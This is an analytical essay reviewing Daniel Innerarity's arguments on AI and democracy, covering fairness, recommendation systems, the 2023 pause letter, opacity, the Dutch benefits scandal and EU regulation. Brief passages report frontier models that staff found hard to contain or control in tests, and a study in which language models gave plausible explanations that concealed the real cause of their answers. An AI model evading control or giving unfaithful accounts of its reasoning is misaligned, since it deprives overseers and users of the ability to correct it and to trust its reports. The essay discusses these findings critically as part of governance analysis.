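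Innerarity overstates the mathematical result when he says that no algorithm can satisfy our different ideas of justice at once. The conflict in the example arises only when the groups differ and the tool makes mistakes, so it shrinks as tools improve. He also calls this conflict a digital variant of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, but the theorem is about a different problem. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, which is as much a problem for elections as for algorithms.

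Fairness also competes with other aims. *Introducción. Desigualdad algorítmica* (2024), which opens a special issue of CIDOB's journal, describes an article in the issue by Marta Cantero Gamito on the risk that courts using AI to save money will lose rigour, as other low-cost services do.

Innerarity wants citizens to deliberate about such choices because he thinks people's interests are not fully formed before they discuss them. Someone who hears how a false accusation affected a neighbour may change her mind about which errors to tolerate. In the UOC interview, he called deliberative democracy a fiction, though one that helps to limit the mere adding up of interests, and admitted that he did not really know how to achieve it.

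### Truth and debate online

Much of the discussion he hopes for now takes place on privately owned platforms. In their 2020 article, Innerarity and Colomina argue that democracy exists so that citizens can decide, not to establish the truth. They see it as a conflict of interpretations in which people are free to hold opinions. But citizens still need some shared information and must be able to call a statement true or false. The article describes an "uberisation" of truth, in which people get content directly from its producers, without journalists or parties in between. Citizens can then access far more than they can understand, so they need interpreters more than before.

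The two writers blame people as well as machines for the spread of false news. They cite Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues (2018), who found that Twitter users were 70% more likely to retweet false news than true news, and that people were more responsible for the difference than bots. They are also wary of measures against disinformation. In their view, Facebook, Google and Twitter became a sort of private censor when they adopted a European code of practice on disinformation in 2018. In Hungary, laws supposedly aimed at disinformation made it easier to persecute the opposition. The article concludes that the digital revolution needs ethics, not censorship. By 2025, Innerarity had come to think that ethical codes were too weak.

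In the UNESCO report, Innerarity looks for the causes in the design of the digital public sphere. He writes of a "platformization of democracy", in which platforms host debate and also shape it, because their algorithms decide which posts people see. Anonymity makes users less responsible, and the abundance of news confuses them. He values fact-checking but expects little from it, since people in a plural society argue more about how to interpret events than about whether they happened. People without an internet connection are missing from the debate.

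Innerarity also says that platforms enclose users in like-minded groups and polarise them. The evidence for this is mixed. During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one for three months, and found no significant change in polarisation. A three-month experiment cannot rule out slower effects, but the result suggests that the ranking algorithm contributes less to polarisation than he supposes.

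### The democracy of recommendations

Innerarity uses the term "democracy of recommendations" for a model that would do without public debate. Governments would use the kind of system Amazon uses to suggest products, and infer from people's digital traces what they "really" want. He considers this more utopian than algorithmic governance, though he told his interviewer that he would not be surprised if powerful people in technology dreamed of imposing it. In a passage that Urteaga quotes, he writes that recommendation systems seem to suit democracy because they suggest instead of imposing, and promise to satisfy preferences instead of prescribing them.

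Innerarity's main objection is that such a system infers people's wishes instead of asking about them. For example, a woman may drive to work every day only because there is no train, and would vote for a railway if she could. A system that tracked her trips would infer that she prefers her car. Innerarity also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions do not always reflect their preferences. Such inferences may be unreliable even in commerce. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that recommender systems lack a coherent normative foundation, although their defenders usually justify them as a way to estimate users' preferences and find good items for them.

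Innerarity also objects that the system gives past preferences power over future ones. People sometimes want to change what they want, and the book's chapter on preferences ends by presenting freedom *from* preferences alongside the freedom to have them. This objection is less decisive, because he accepts that designers could give long-term and considered preferences more weight than momentary ones.

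The third objection is that the model treats citizens as isolated consumers. They can report whether they are satisfied, but nobody asks them what sort of society they want. Every resident of a street may want to park outside their own front door, but a council that granted all these wishes would leave no room to walk. Innerarity uses Rousseau's distinction between the will of all, the sum of private wishes, and the general will, which people form by considering society as a whole. In his interview with Silverio, he said it would be a mistake to reduce the people to their digital traces, because citizens have to reflect on whether their decisions are compatible with those of others.

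Innerarity, whose book *La libertad democrática* (2023) is about freedom, thinks citizens would lose theirs under this model. Governments already guide people mildly through what the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein named nudging in 2008. Planners arrange the options so that most people choose the one the planners favour, for instance by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Innerarity describes a related paternalism in algorithmic societies, which satisfy desires, steer people with incentives and suggest what to do next. In exchange for this comfort, people give up the freedom to examine and reconsider their preferences. The planners behind a pension nudge can defend its purpose in public, but a system that learns by trial and error what keeps people clicking may steer them towards something no official chose.

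### Ballots, old influences and models that ask

Elections also add up preferences, and voters don't have to give reasons. Innerarity's contrast between reflective citizens and impulsive consumers is too generous to voters, as he partly admits when he writes that their behaviour often contradicts it. The remaining difference is that a voter knows she is voting, so she can prepare, argue about it beforehand and use her vote to punish a government. Someone who watches a video does not know that she is helping to set transport policy. Deliberation doesn't replace counting votes, because people who still disagree after a long discussion have to vote.

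His interviewer at the UOC also objected that radio and television influenced opinions long before algorithms did, and asked whether the autonomous citizen was only a useful fiction. He replied with his diagnosis of digital hysteria, which did not answer the question. He gives a better answer in the UNESCO report, where he says that AI allows influence that is individual and usually imperceptible. A party's opponents can see a misleading broadcast advertisement and respond to it, but they cannot respond to a message that only one voter has received.

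The newest objection is that language models can ask people what they want. A council could use a model to interview every resident about a new tram line, follow up vague answers and present each resident with their neighbours' objections. This would answer much of the complaint about inferring preferences. It could also help with isolation, since a model has already helped small groups in Britain agree on statements about contested questions. Innerarity leaves room for such uses, as he sees a possible convergence between deliberative theory and Russell's idea of machines that begin uncertain about people's aims. But whoever runs the interviews chooses the questions, and the model's wording can steer people. In the UNESCO report, Innerarity requires that citizens be able to challenge the objectives, so residents would also need a way to ask why the council was offering only a tram line.

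## Control, explanation and regulation

Innerarity wants people to calm down about AI before they decide how to control it. In the UNESCO report, he illustrates the mood swings behind "digital hysteria" with two headlines from *MIT Technology Review*. In early 2013, the magazine announced that big data would save politics. In autumn 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, it warned on its cover that technology was threatening democracy. He thinks people who see a technology's course as inevitable grow passive, because intervening seems either unnecessary or impossible.

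Innerarity is sometimes too calm about AI. In his 2023 column for *Esprit*, he mentioned a young man who had killed himself after talking to a chatbot. He wrote that people treated this as new, as if they had forgotten the suicides that followed Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. But a chatbot replies to a person in distress, which a novel cannot do. He left the comparison out of the book. The UNESCO report also oddly recommends that governments "ensure a balanced and preventive narrative" about AI so that citizens feel protected, although a government that buys AI systems is a poor judge of balance.

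### The case against a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter received more than 30,000 signatures, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). Innerarity opposed the proposed pause within weeks and repeated most of his objections in the book.

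Innerarity's best objection to the pause is practical. Countries compete over AI, so he finds a binding worldwide rule unimaginable, and he sees no reason for the leading companies to risk their position voluntarily. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable, with governments stepping in if companies refused, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they did not say how verification would work. They did ask for regulators to track large pools of computing power, which would help because training a leading model requires a great deal of it.

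He also feared that a ban would lead developers to train models in secret and make a largely open field opaque. But the field was already becoming less open when OpenAI released GPT-4, eight days before the letter, and withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Secret training is a risk, but it is part of the enforcement problem, and inspection would address both.

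Innerarity asks whether a pause should stop research or its applications, and warns against interrupting work on medicine, energy saving and climate change. The organisers had already written, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), that they were not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. A hospital, for example, could have gone on developing software to read X-rays. His warning therefore applies only to benefits that depend on the next general-purpose model.

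Innerarity thinks the letter's signatories exaggerated AI's powers and so distracted people from existing problems, though the letter did mention propaganda and job losses. He also asks how the threat can be so grave if six months are enough to neutralise it. This misreads the proposal. The signatories wanted "at least" six months to draft safety protocols and arrange outside audits. They were still very optimistic, since the protocols were supposed to make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

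Innerarity was also suspicious of some supporters' motives. He wrote that a pause might suit both companies that had fallen behind and those that already had large models. In the French column he singled out Elon Musk, who had dismantled ethics committees in his own companies. Musk had registered a new AI company about two weeks before the letter appeared. But the pause could still be a sound proposal even if some of its supporters would profit from it.

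Instead of a pause in AI development, Innerarity argues that regulation and technology must develop together. He borrows an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, of sailors who have to repair their ship at sea because they cannot bring it into port. The image still leaves room for slowing development, since sailors might want to slow a damaged ship while they repair it.

### The reply from inside the laboratories

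Events in late 2026 have weakened the charge of exaggeration. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. Staff had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Innerarity had seen no reason for a leading company to slow down voluntarily, but OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

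The Axios report also supports his worry about secrecy. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, in which case the public would know least about the most powerful systems. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer described three remedies proposed by members of the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of these proposals is law, and none would bind a Chinese laboratory, so Innerarity may still be right that a worldwide pause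 is out of reach. But evaluators inside the companies would address much of his objection about hidden training.

Innerarity also has his own reasons to favour approval before release. In the UNESCO report, he argues that oversight must begin before harm occurs, because people often cannot undo the damage once a technology is in use. He adds that it may be necessary to stop or reject certain applications. This is hard to reconcile with his argument against the pause, which he ends by writing that stopping things will not integrate AI fairly into human life. He does not favour speed for its own sake, however, and warned Silverio in 2025 that technological accelerationism threatens democracy. Since the November report, he does not appear to have explained how a government should slow a company that is moving too fast.

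### Why ethics codes are not enough

Innerarity writes that ethics may restrain AI too little, while a pause restrains it too much. Institutions have issued so many ethical codes that each new one adds less than the last. He accepts that some companies use ethics to avoid regulation, but his main complaint is that codes of conduct tell people how to use a technology well and leave out how the technology itself changes the conditions of self-government. No code would limit the power of the blameless search engine in his example, but a law can. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, requires Google to share some search data with rival search engines.

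Innerarity draws the contrast with ethics too sharply. Ethicists can also object to concentrated power, and many do. He answers that an arrangement can be judged in terms other than good and bad, and that people who treat politics as applied ethics lose this second way of judging. For example, citizens may want to break up a monopoly even though nobody in the company has done anything wrong. The distinction is fair, but it counts against codes of conduct more than against ethics as a whole. In the UNESCO report he still recommends company ethics committees and codes of good practice, and he commends the code on data and AI of the provincial government of Gipuzkoa, in the Basque Country.

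### Three kinds of opacity

Most of these measures depend on someone being able to find out what a system does. Innerarity told his UOC interviewer that AI brings a "radical opacity", and that he wants to distinguish between kinds of opacity and demand the right level of transparency for each. The book distinguishes intentional, objective and emergent opacity.

Intentional opacity is secrecy. A company may want it to protect a product, and a tax office may want it so that evaders do not learn what triggers an inspection. The maker of COMPAS, an American tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, treated its method as a trade secret. A Wisconsin judge considered a COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis objected that he could not examine how the company had calculated it, but the state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. The remedy for intentional opacity is a legal duty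 to disclose, to the public where possible and otherwise to an inspector who keeps the secret.

Objective opacity comes from the complexity of the technology, so disclosure alone does little to reduce it. Someone given all the numbers inside a neural network would understand it no better. An article on explainable AI from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, describes efforts to build simpler models, such as decision trees, whose steps a person can trace. Even then, a complete explanation of one decision would have many elements. A government could reasonably insist on a simple model for prison sentences but accept a complex one for sorting mail.

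Emergent opacity appears as a system learns and people use it. A recommendation system that retrains every night may behave in March in ways that nobody could have found in January, so it needs monitoring after launch as well as inspection before it. In the UNESCO report, Innerarity proposes public agencies that would supervise each phase of a technology's life, an approach best suited to this kind of opacity.

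### Explanation as a shared task

These remedies demand more time and knowledge than most people have. Innerarity (2021), in *Making the black box society transparent*, concluded that such systems are too complex for individuals to grasp and that people can understand them only collectively. The matching chapter of the book has sections on the "overloaded individual" and on "digital resignation", in which people accept whatever terms appear on the screen because they cannot check them all. Similarly, hardly any patient reads the trial data for a medicine, but a regulator does, and doctors report side effects. In a passage that Urteaga quotes, Innerarity calls for "a new architecture of justification and control" in which people can examine and critically review automatic decisions.

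Sharing the work helps less when nobody understands a system's inner workings than when somebody understands each part. But a committee can still run thousands of cases through the system and compare the results. It would learn what the system does, though not fully why, and that may be enough to forbid its use. It could also notice patterns that no individual explanation would reveal. A rejected applicant may learn that her income was too low, but not that the system rejects most applicants from her neighbourhood. The HIIG article proposes a public advocate to represent such collective interests.

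A system's operators can also explain its decisions without making the system transparent. Judges, similarly, give reasons for their rulings although nobody can inspect their brains. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining an algorithm's decision by telling the person affected what would have changed the result. A bank could tell a rejected customer that she would have got the loan if she had earned €3,000 more. She could use this information without seeing any code. On this view, an explanation succeeds if the person can understand it, challenge it or act on it, and much of the opacity that troubles Innerarity could remain.

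A convincing explanation may still be false. In a 2023 study of language models, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but the plausible reasons they gave almost never mentioned the pattern. The researchers detected this by comparing many answers, which a user who sees only one answer cannot do, so the result supports Innerarity's case for institutions that test systems on behalf of everyone.

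Stamboliev (2024), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, is more sceptical, calling transparency a limited goal and the wrong one if pursued alone. She agrees with the researcher Bran Knowles that no one can measure whether explainable AI succeeds and that most people have little opportunity to stop an AI system anyway. Innerarity partly meets this criticism by asking for contestability as well as explanations, since a benefits claimant who receives a clear reason but has nowhere to appeal is hardly better off.

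### Responsibility and the Dutch benefits scandal

In the book's introduction, Innerarity asks who decides when apparently nobody does. The Dutch benefits case shows how hard that question can be to answer. The official findings are more critical of the people involved than Innerarity's account in the UOC interview, which describes a misunderstood language mistake.

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by risk, and officials then checked the riskiest by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model used nationality as an indicator, which it judged unlawful and discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), its report on the wider scandal. Officials had pursued parents as fraudsters over missing documents and small errors. Under an all-or-nothing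 reading of the law, parents who could not account for a small part of their costs had to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The courts accepted this reading for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

The model selected files, but people wrote the law, chose the indicators, examined the files, demanded the money and rejected the appeals. A poor command of Dutch may have made matters worse for some families, but fluent speakers suffered under the same rules. The case is therefore weak evidence that humans supply the common sense machines lack, but better evidence for Innerarity's claim that automation makes responsibility harder to trace. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that officials received no information about why an application had a high score. An official could blame the score, the model's designers could blame the government's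 campaign against fraud, and a judge could blame the statute. Putting a person at the end of the process did not make anyone answerable for it. The book seems to leave more room for this conclusion than the interview does, since one of its sections is headed "Too many humans in the loop".

### Delegation that stays open to review

Innerarity wants an idea of control that keeps the digital world within human understanding and direction without ruining its performance. He does not conclude that people should make every decision themselves. Using a formula from the sociologist Helga Nowotny, he argues that we should avoid both the illusion of control and the surrender of it. According to Urteaga, the chapter on control is about the conditions under which delegation can itself be a form of control.

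Innerarity may have in mind the kind of control a parliament has over a central bank. A parliament that lets the bank set interest rates gives up the monthly decision, but it keeps control of inflation policy if it sets the bank's goal, receives regular reports and can change the law. An algorithm that allocates hospital appointments could be controlled in a similar way. Doctors would not check each appointment, but a public body would set the priorities, patients could appeal, and the hospital could switch the system off.

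Innerarity's example is Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited steam-powered road locomotives to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. He says the law responded to a growing number of cars, but there were no cars yet. The mistake doesn't affect his point, which is that people eventually learned they could control vehicles through safer designs and better rules, without keeping them at walking pace.

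Much of that learning came from accidents, which were terrible for the victims but left society able to correct its rules. Innerarity warns that people often cannot undo the damage from AI, which limits the comparison. Delegation also assumes that whoever receives the task will stay within its terms. The employees in the Axios report doubt that their strongest models will do so, and reviewing such systems after the event may be too late.

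### What governments should do

In the UNESCO report, Innerarity says opponents of regulation can always object to its timing. They argue that rules would stifle a new technology and then, once it is widespread, that its popularity proves consumers accept it. He wants oversight to be independent and not to rely on fines alone, because he thinks large companies can usually pay them quickly, whatever the amount. He overstates this, since the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the worst violations.

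His other recommendations include audits, labels on AI-generated content, national strategies with proper budgets, and rules that treat data as a public good. He does not rank them or settle what an auditor may do after finding a fault. He writes that the people's sovereignty can take the form of audits. But an audit by itself is only an expert opinion, so this is true only if somebody answerable to voters can act on the results.

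This is a reason to bring digitalisation into parliamentary politics, as Innerarity recommends in the book's chapter on parliament. Technologies escape criticism because they seem "too complex to regulate", in a phrase that Urteaga reports, and too powerful to reject. Innerarity thinks democracy has advanced when people began to argue about things they had taken for granted, such as customs, the body and inequality, and he wants them to argue about technology too. He suggests regular work with parliamentary science committees, and committees for the future to keep rules from becoming obsolete too soon. Finland's parliament has had such a committee since 1993. The Dutch case offers mixed support, because parliament had passed the harsh law, but two of its members, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, helped journalists to expose the consequences.

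### The European Union and the rest of the world

Innerarity presents the European Union as the place that regulates AI most effectively and fastest. China was faster in one respect, as its binding rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. In the book, Innerarity says the Act took four years to pass and allowed another two for implementation. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law about three years later, in mid-2024. The four-year figure is right only if the count starts with the Commission's white paper of February 2020.

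His figure of two years only roughly matches the original timetable. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, most other rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were due in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring and public benefits, to as late as December 2027, and those for regulated products to August 2028. Even under the original timetable, the last of the main rules would apply more than six years after the law was first proposed.

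Innerarity sees the slow pace of legislation as a sign of the subject's complexity, not of negligence. In the UNESCO report, he notes that early drafts of the law overlooked generative AI, which became a central issue only in the final stages. He concludes that legislators should be ready to revise the law. Supporters of a pause could draw a different conclusion, since a law that takes six years to apply will often have been written for earlier technology.

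Europe's rules have less effect if Europe depends on American or Chinese companies for the technology. *A framework for democratic AI governance*, a policy brief for 2026–2028 from the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, argues that the EU can avoid having to choose between the two powers by building participation, equality, transparency and the rule of law into the whole life cycle of AI. Innerarity similarly wants AI to be democratic, and told UOC that people should intervene explicitly, and even politically, throughout a system's life.

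In the UNESCO report, however, Innerarity argues more for universal standards than for European independence, as one would expect in advice to a world organisation. He wants states to keep pursuing a shared digital space despite their rivalry, and calls the internet a global common good. His argument about search engines also suggests that he should not expect too much from European ownership. A company in Munich with Google's share of searches would have the same power over what people find, although European courts and parliaments could hold it to account more easily.
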